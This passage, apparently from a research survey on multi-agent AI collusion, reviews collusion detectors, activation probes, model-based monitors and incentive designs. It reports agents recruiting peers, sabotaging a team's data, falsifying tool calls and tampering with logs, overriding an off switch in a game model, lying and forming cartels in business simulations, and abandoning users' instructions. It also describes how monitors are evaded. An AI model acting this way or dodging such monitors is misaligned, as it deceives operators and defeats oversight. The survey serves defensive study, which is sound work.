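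z = (observed − average after shuffling) / standard deviation = (0 − 10) / 1.6 ≈ −6

This is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove collusion. The suppliers might serve different regions, and the auctions might alternate between those regions. The comparison with honest episodes helps only if some of those episodes include the same arrangement.

Ghanem also applies the limit from Pinsker's inequality to a monitor that sees only a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages. If D is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, α is the false alarm rate, and the messages contribute evidence independently, then

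detection rate ≤ α + √(ρD / 2)

With D = 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that sees every message can catch at most 51% of cases, and one that sees a quarter of the messages can catch at most 26%. Ghanem suggests linking an agent's records across sessions through a stable identity, so that weak evidence can add up.

Nobody yet knows how well this detector works. Ghanem describes the experiments in detail, but the published result tables contain placeholder values. The design is useful mainly as a list of what an outside monitor could measure.

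### Activity inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a particular pattern in them. After a recruiter's message, a probe might detect a change in the target's activations even if the target's replies still look normal. But an agent that reads the same message and refuses may show a similar change, because it has also processed a proposal to misbehave.

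Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had instructions to collude. Training finds the direction d along which the activations of colluding and honest agents differ most. An agent with activations z then gets the score

s = z · d

and the monitor combines the scores of the whole group. One method takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the other two. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, the highest is 2.1 and the difference is 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0. If all four agents score about 2 because they are discussing a fraud case, the highest score is still about 2, but the difference is close to zero. Rose and colleagues found that no single method was best for every task, and their theory gives no reason to expect one.

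They tested the probes on new tasks without retraining them. In a card game where one agent secretly told another which cards remained, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs. The test included only 20 honest runs, too few to establish a false alarm rate as low as 1%. On other tasks, including sabotaging code reviews and slanting news stories, the best method caught only 38% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate.

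Mohsin and Rahman question what such probes detect. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused it. Rose and colleagues' probe could not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

Mohsin and Rahman then trained two probes of their own. One was trained on instructed colluders, with refusers among the honest examples, and the other on agents that all received the same invitation and chose whether to accept it. They reprocessed the agents' messages without the instruction and private messages to find out how much each probe relied on the instruction.

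| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 86% | 45% |

The probe that looked better in ordinary use responded mostly to the instruction to collude. It flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders had received the instruction but never acted on it. The probe trained on free choices detected the decision to collude better, but it missed more than half of the attempts.

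A target that turns down a recruiter is in much the same position as the refusers, so a probe might flag an agent that behaved well. The alarm could still be useful if the operator treats it as a sign that someone has approached the agent, and then looks for the sender.

A recruiter that became misaligned in training might have no suspicious instructions. To simulate this, Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave every agent honest instructions. The probe trained on instructed colluders still almost always scored these agents higher than honest ones (AUROC 0.995). At its existing threshold, it flagged every run with such agents but also 21% to 28% of honest runs. The other probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of colluding runs. The probes may have detected traces of the training text rather than the goal, and the test covered only ten scenarios.

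Results are weaker when nobody told the agents to collude. In the experiment where agents reviewed each other's work, three of the five methods that Rose and colleagues tried were no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than chance on another set of uninstructed cases, but a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 on them because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Reading the messages can sometimes work better than looking inside the model.

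Agents may also behave differently when they know about a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was watching their activations, the monitor caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. It caught 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss.

Probes need access to the model's internal workings. A developer can use them on its own models, and an operator can use them on models with published weights, but a company that rents a closed model usually can't.

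### Rare recruitment and frequent false alarms

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when recruitment is rare. Suppose a company's agents send 1,000,000 messages a day and 100 of them are recruitment attempts. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 recruiting messages
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 innocent messages

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At two minutes per alert, a person would need about 336 hours to check one day's alerts. These figures assume a detector better than the probes described above.

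Grouping the alerts by sender can make recruiters much easier to find. Suppose 10,000 agents each send 100 messages a day, and 10 of them are recruiters that each send 10 recruiting messages a day. An honest agent triggers about one false alert a day, while a recruiter triggers about ten alerts. If the company investigates only agents with at least seven alerts in a day, it will flag nearly all the recruiters and, on average, fewer than one honest agent.

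This assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among honest agents, which they probably won't be. An agent that coordinates other agents' work might trigger the detector with every message. If 100 honest coordinators caused all the false alarms, the company would investigate about 110 agents to find the 10 recruiters. That is still far less work than checking 10,094 messages. But the gain disappears if each recruiter sends only one recruiting message a day, because its alerts no longer stand out.

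The company could also filter alerts by what the target does next. Suppose 40% of the flagged recruiting messages lead the target to do something unusual within an hour, such as using a permission for the first time, and the same happens by coincidence after 0.5% of the flagged innocent messages. Keeping only the alerts followed by unusual behavior would leave 38 real alerts and about 50 false ones.

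| What the company investigates | Real cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged message | 95 messages | 9,999 messages |
| Agents with seven or more alerts, false alarms random | About 10 agents | About 1 agent |
| Agents with seven or more alerts, false alarms from coordinators | About 10 agents | 100 agents |
| Flagged messages followed by unusual behaviour | 38 messages | About 50 messages |

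The last approach leaves out 57 flagged attempts that had no visible effect, even though a failed attempt also shows that an agent is trying to recruit others. It may also alert people only after the customer database has been sent outside the company. It makes sense to use both kinds of grouping, and to have software delay the most damaging actions until someone has checked them.

Watching for longer also raises the risk of a false alarm, because a monitor that checks the same group every hour has many chances to raise one. Rose and colleagues describe a way to control this risk with a running total of evidence, W, that starts at 1. After each observation, the monitor multiplies W by a factor that is large when collusion explains the observation better than honest behavior does, and that averages no more than 1 for honest groups. It raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen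 false alarm rate. For a 1% rate the threshold is 100, so a group whose factor is 3 each time reaches 81 after four observations and triggers the alarm at 243 after the fifth.

The chance that an honest group ever triggers this alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor watches. Monitoring 10,000 honest groups could still produce up to 100 false alarms in total. The guarantee also depends on knowing how honest groups behave. Rose and colleagues left large-scale testing of the method for later work.

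### Monitors that are themselves models

Nobody can read a million messages a day, so language models have to do much of the monitoring. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their habits and conventions. It might then treat a strange phrase as normal, or miss an assumption that a different reader would question. Denamganaï therefore suggests repeating PoPLi with an outsider from another provider.

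A little evidence supports using a monitor from a different model family than the agents it watches. Mohsin and Rahman's committee members ran on Qwen3-14B. At a 1% false alarm rate, a judge using the same model caught 10% of attempts, and a judge using Mistral-Small-24B caught 25%. But the Mistral model is larger, and both judges had the same AUROC, so the difference may have little to do with family. Claude Haiku 5.5 monitored sellers from a different family and couldn't tell honest markets from colluding ones.

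A recruiter's argument may also persuade the monitor that reads it. If several agents agree that a "poisoned" peer has nothing to lose, the monitor may accept this as a fact about the task and see their request as reasonable. The AI readers in the July investigation had a similar weakness and often took the agents' point of view. A monitor from another model family offers some protection because it may find different arguments convincing, but it can still be persuaded.

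The July investigation shows how hard it is to do without such readers. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records. The model's search for falsified tool calls missed several cases, including some by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the message board. The model was also so unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators combined the two categories in one of their analyses.

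An operator can depend less on any one model by using monitors from different model families and having a person review cases where the monitors disagree. People can also check a random sample of messages that no monitor flagged to get some idea of how much the monitors miss.

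## Can agents be made to refuse recruitment and report it?

Developers can make agents refuse some recruitment attempts, but there is very little evidence that agents will report a recruiter to a human. In one small experiment, a team of agents objected to a saboteur, refused to use its work and undid its changes, but complained to another agent. Training agents to be more suspicious may also make them aggressive or hard to correct. Operators can instead change the rules and rewards that agents work under, though most of these measures are still proposals.

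### What refusing, warning and reporting require

An agent that refuses recruitment protects only what it controls. If the backup agent in the retailer example had turned down the report agent and said nothing, the report agent could have tried another agent. Warning other agents makes the next attempt harder, and telling a human can get the recruiter shut down.

An agent can do any of these only if it first recognises the approach. Anthropic tested part of this skill by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. When the informant lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But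 a recruiter's target may have no other reports to compare, as when the backup agent heard about the recovery drill only from the report agent.

The target also has to know whose instructions count. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated in July 2026 because nobody had asked it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated its peer's message as authorisation and carried on.

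*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It concludes that building agents that are corrigible but still refuse misuse is an unsolved problem. An agent may also have several principals with conflicting interests, such as its developer, its operator and its user.

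A warning works only if other agents believe it. In another experiment, Anthropic divided information among groups of four agents so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice and the facts only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right choice in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. An agent that has noticed a recruiter is in a similar position to one that holds a decisive fact, because it may not speak up or the others may not listen. Making agents more trusting would make them more likely to believe a warning, but also easier to deceive.

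A report has to reach somebody who can act on it. No agent told a human about the July attack. OpenAI says one of its own teams saw message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed. The company has since connected its monitors to automatic alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The same procedure could handle reports from agents, though OpenAI doesn't describe a way for agents to make them.

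*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that agents should be able to whistleblow, which means breaking a duty of confidentiality to protect the public. Reporting a recruiter to the agent's own operator is a much smaller step, because it breaks no confidence. Reporting is harder when the recruiter works for another company and the report would have to include that company's private data.

### How one team treated a saboteur

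In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, the blogger computationalphilosopher had six agents study random networks in a shared workspace. All six ran on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a small OpenAI model. One agent, the coordinator, randomly assigned the others to be the auditor, the analyst or one of three simulation leads. Each agent kept an encrypted diary that its teammates couldn't read.

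In six of the 11 runs, one agent also received a secret briefing that presented five distortions of the data and the report as "non-negotiable scientific standards". The experimenter had to trick the model this way because it had refused direct instructions to commit fraud. The results depended heavily on the saboteur's role.

- **Simulation lead.** In one run, the auditor read the saboteur's code and found a distortion before it had produced any data. The auditor told the coordinator, which demanded a correction six times without success. The analyst refused to use the data, and the team submitted an incomplete study. In another run, the coordinator wrote a script to undo the saboteur's changes, the saboteur wrote one to restore them, and both kept improving their scripts.
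- **Analyst.** The auditor noticed that the saboteur was altering every measurement. The saboteur kept the alteration but documented it, and the auditor approved the work.
- **Auditor.** The saboteur used its position to change the other agents' code at least six times. They kept reversing the changes, but the final data were the corrupted version.

The analyst's case is the most relevant to recruitment, because the saboteur gave its teammate a reason to accept the distortion and the teammate did. Openly defending a distortion as good method worked better than producing bad data without explanation. An agent can therefore notice that something is wrong and still let a colleague talk it out of acting. The experimenter suspects the auditor's instructions encouraged it to check the paperwork more than the science.

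With only six sabotage runs, one model and one task, the experiment can't give a reliable detection rate. It also can't show what the agents would have done if the coordinator had been the saboteur. In that case, the auditor would have sent its complaint to the saboteur.

Agents sometimes ask a human for help. Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory programming tasks, and many of the truces the copies reached included an apology, a clean-up of malicious code and a request for human help. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 episodes, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those truces included a request for help. The agents often locked one another out before reaching a truce, so the request could come after much of the damage.

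Some agents in the July attack resisted without reporting anything. OpenAI says some took destructive action to stop their peers from transferring private data, which suggests that an agent willing to oppose its peers won't necessarily tell a human about them.

### Instructions and training that might help

Instructions and training can both make agents harder to influence. In *Mind Viruses*, a warning about self-spreading ideas was enough to stop them, and Ju and colleagues trained honest agents to resist a hostile debater. But those experiments measured only resistance, so an agent could do well on both without reporting the attempt to influence it.

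OpenAI has measured how its ordinary safeguards affect a related problem. After the July attack, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the security test that the July agents were taking. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses in production. OpenAI doesn't say which part of the setup caused the drop, or whether another agent was trying to persuade the model.

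OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when other agents try to persuade them to do something else. It has not reported how well this works. Such training would have to teach agents to tell unauthorised instructions from reasonable requests, or they would start refusing reasonable requests from other agents.

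### What it costs to make agents suspicious

Training agents to cooperate may lead them to defer to a recruiter, as OpenAI believes its subagent training did. Training them to resist other agents also has risks. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and training to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Claude Opus 4.8, and he says the behaviour disappeared.

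*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and that the other kinds of misconduct had disappeared. Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once, we can't tell how much the training against adversarial agents contributed. Opus 4.8 also did worse in business than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs suspects this was partly because the model used up its working memory too quickly.

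The misconduct later came back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Either Anthropic had brought back some of the training, or something else can produce the same behaviour. Ruthlessness was also not necessary for success. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

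An agent rewarded for doing well against dishonest rivals could plausibly learn to treat every rival as dishonest. Cartels are a different problem because they involve collusion. An agent that is hard to exploit may still be easy to recruit if the recruiter offers it a share of the profit.

Anderson also worries that training agents to resist exploitation could tie them more closely to their current goal and make them less willing to accept correction, though he doesn't cite a direct test of this. But flexible agents can also fail their users. In several of Anthropic's episodes with contradictory tasks, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which programming language performed best. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

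### How agents that accept correction can form a group that doesn't

Even if every agent accepts correction when it works alone, a group of them may not. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this in a mathematical model. It extends an earlier game in which one agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

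e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent doesn't know u. Its belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

So an agent waits when it is unsure enough of its own judgement. If σ and β are both 1, an agent that expects the action to be worth 0.48 will wait, and one that expects 0.52 will act without asking.

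Now suppose that two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and one manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and the result is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β still equal to 1. Acting means launching a campaign in a way that overrides the manager's off switch. The table gives agent 1's expected result, followed by agent 2's.

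| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48. By this measure, both accept correction.

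But suppose both agents are switched on and waiting. Agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting, because the manager can then no longer run only the other campaign. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting, with an expected result of 0.10 instead of 0.03. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can now gain by changing only its own choice. Both campaigns launch without approval, although each agent's expected result was better when both were waiting.

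This happens because the results of the two campaigns don't simply add up. If they did, neither agent's choice would affect what the other should do, and both would wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of agents, but even a small departure from simple addition can change the outcome. An agent that launches only when it expects more than 0.5 will wait if it is alone and expects 0.4 from its campaign. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, its own launch is worth 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it launches too.

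The model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. Real agents do communicate, which could help them agree to wait but could also help a recruiter. In the example, agent 2 prefers to do whatever it expects agent 1 to do, so a recruiter could get agent 2 to bypass the manager just by convincing it that agent 1 was about to launch anyway.

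The result also depends on the agents being able to override the off switch. If the firm's software launched nothing without the manager's approval, neither agent could act first, whatever it believed.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, earlier studied a case closer to recruitment, in which a defending agent faces a hostile one. They worked out what the defender must believe about the situation and about human rationality to keep asking for supervision. Neither result comes from tests on language models. A study by Shen and colleagues, cited by Anderson, gives some evidence of a similar effect in practice. It found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

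### Rules and incentives outside the model

Operators can also change the conditions that agents work under. Most of these measures have been tested only indirectly, if at all.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limits on who may assign work | Anthropic tested a prompt that put one agent in charge, but not against a recruiter |
| Verified identity | Lee and Tiwari tested name tags on messages, but against a self-copying prompt |
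| Mixed model families | Experiments show that copies of a model often fail alike, but not that mixed teams resist recruiters |
| A safe way to stop | OpenAI has announced training but no results |
| Bounties for reports | Proposal only |

Telling agents who is in charge may not achieve much by itself. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, it told some groups to take their assignments from one agent, the "CEO". All the games were bad, and having a CEO made little difference, but Anthropic wasn't testing whether the agents would refuse assignments from anyone else. Having software reject assignments from unauthorised senders would be safer than relying on agents to refuse them.

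A lasting, verified identity would let agents build a reputation, which Anthropic notes they currently lack. But it wouldn't prevent an agent from abusing an official role. In the sabotage experiment, the official auditor did the most damage. An auditor needs permission to read other agents' code, but not to change it.

Using different model families makes it less likely that one argument will persuade every agent on a team. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model made very similar choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch.

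But mixing model families, which makes it harder for a recruiter to win over every agent, also makes it easier to win over at least one. Suppose a recruiter's argument has a 30% chance of working on any given model, and copies of a model always respond alike. If two agents are copies, the recruiter has a 30% chance of winning over both and the same chance of winning over at least one. If they run on unrelated models that respond independently, its chance of winning over both falls to 9%, but its chance of winning over at least one rises to 51%.

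The recruiting argument that worked best in July was that an agent with a spoiled run had nothing to lose. Giving agents a safe way to stop would weaken that argument. OpenAI plans to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose an agent has an impossible task, success scores 1, failure scores 0, and a peer's scheme for cheating has a 10% chance of working. Joining the scheme has an expected score of 0.1, which is better than stopping if stopping scores 0, but worse if stopping scores 0.3.

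The same reward could make agents give up too easily. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also do better on average by stopping and taking the reward of 0.3. OpenAI could avoid this by rewarding agents for stopping only when the task is impossible, but its graders would have to identify those tasks, and a task that no model has solved may still be possible.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving agents a bounty for reporting a peer's suspicious behaviour if a human or automated overseer verifies the report. The platform could also run "shadow agents" that look for collusion but take no part in the work, so they have less to gain from colluding.

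The size of the payments would matter. If a verified report earns a bounty B and a false one costs a fine C, an agent gains by reporting whenever it thinks the chance of misconduct is above

C / (B + C)

If an agent receives a bounty of 10 for a correct report and a fine of 2 for a false one, it gains on average by reporting whenever the probability of misconduct is above one in six, so most of its reports could be false. A higher fine would reduce false reports, but it would also discourage an agent that had good but incomplete evidence. Agents might also provoke misconduct to collect the bounty, and a recruiter that expected to be reported could report its target first. The overseer would therefore have to check both agents' records before acting on either one's complaint.
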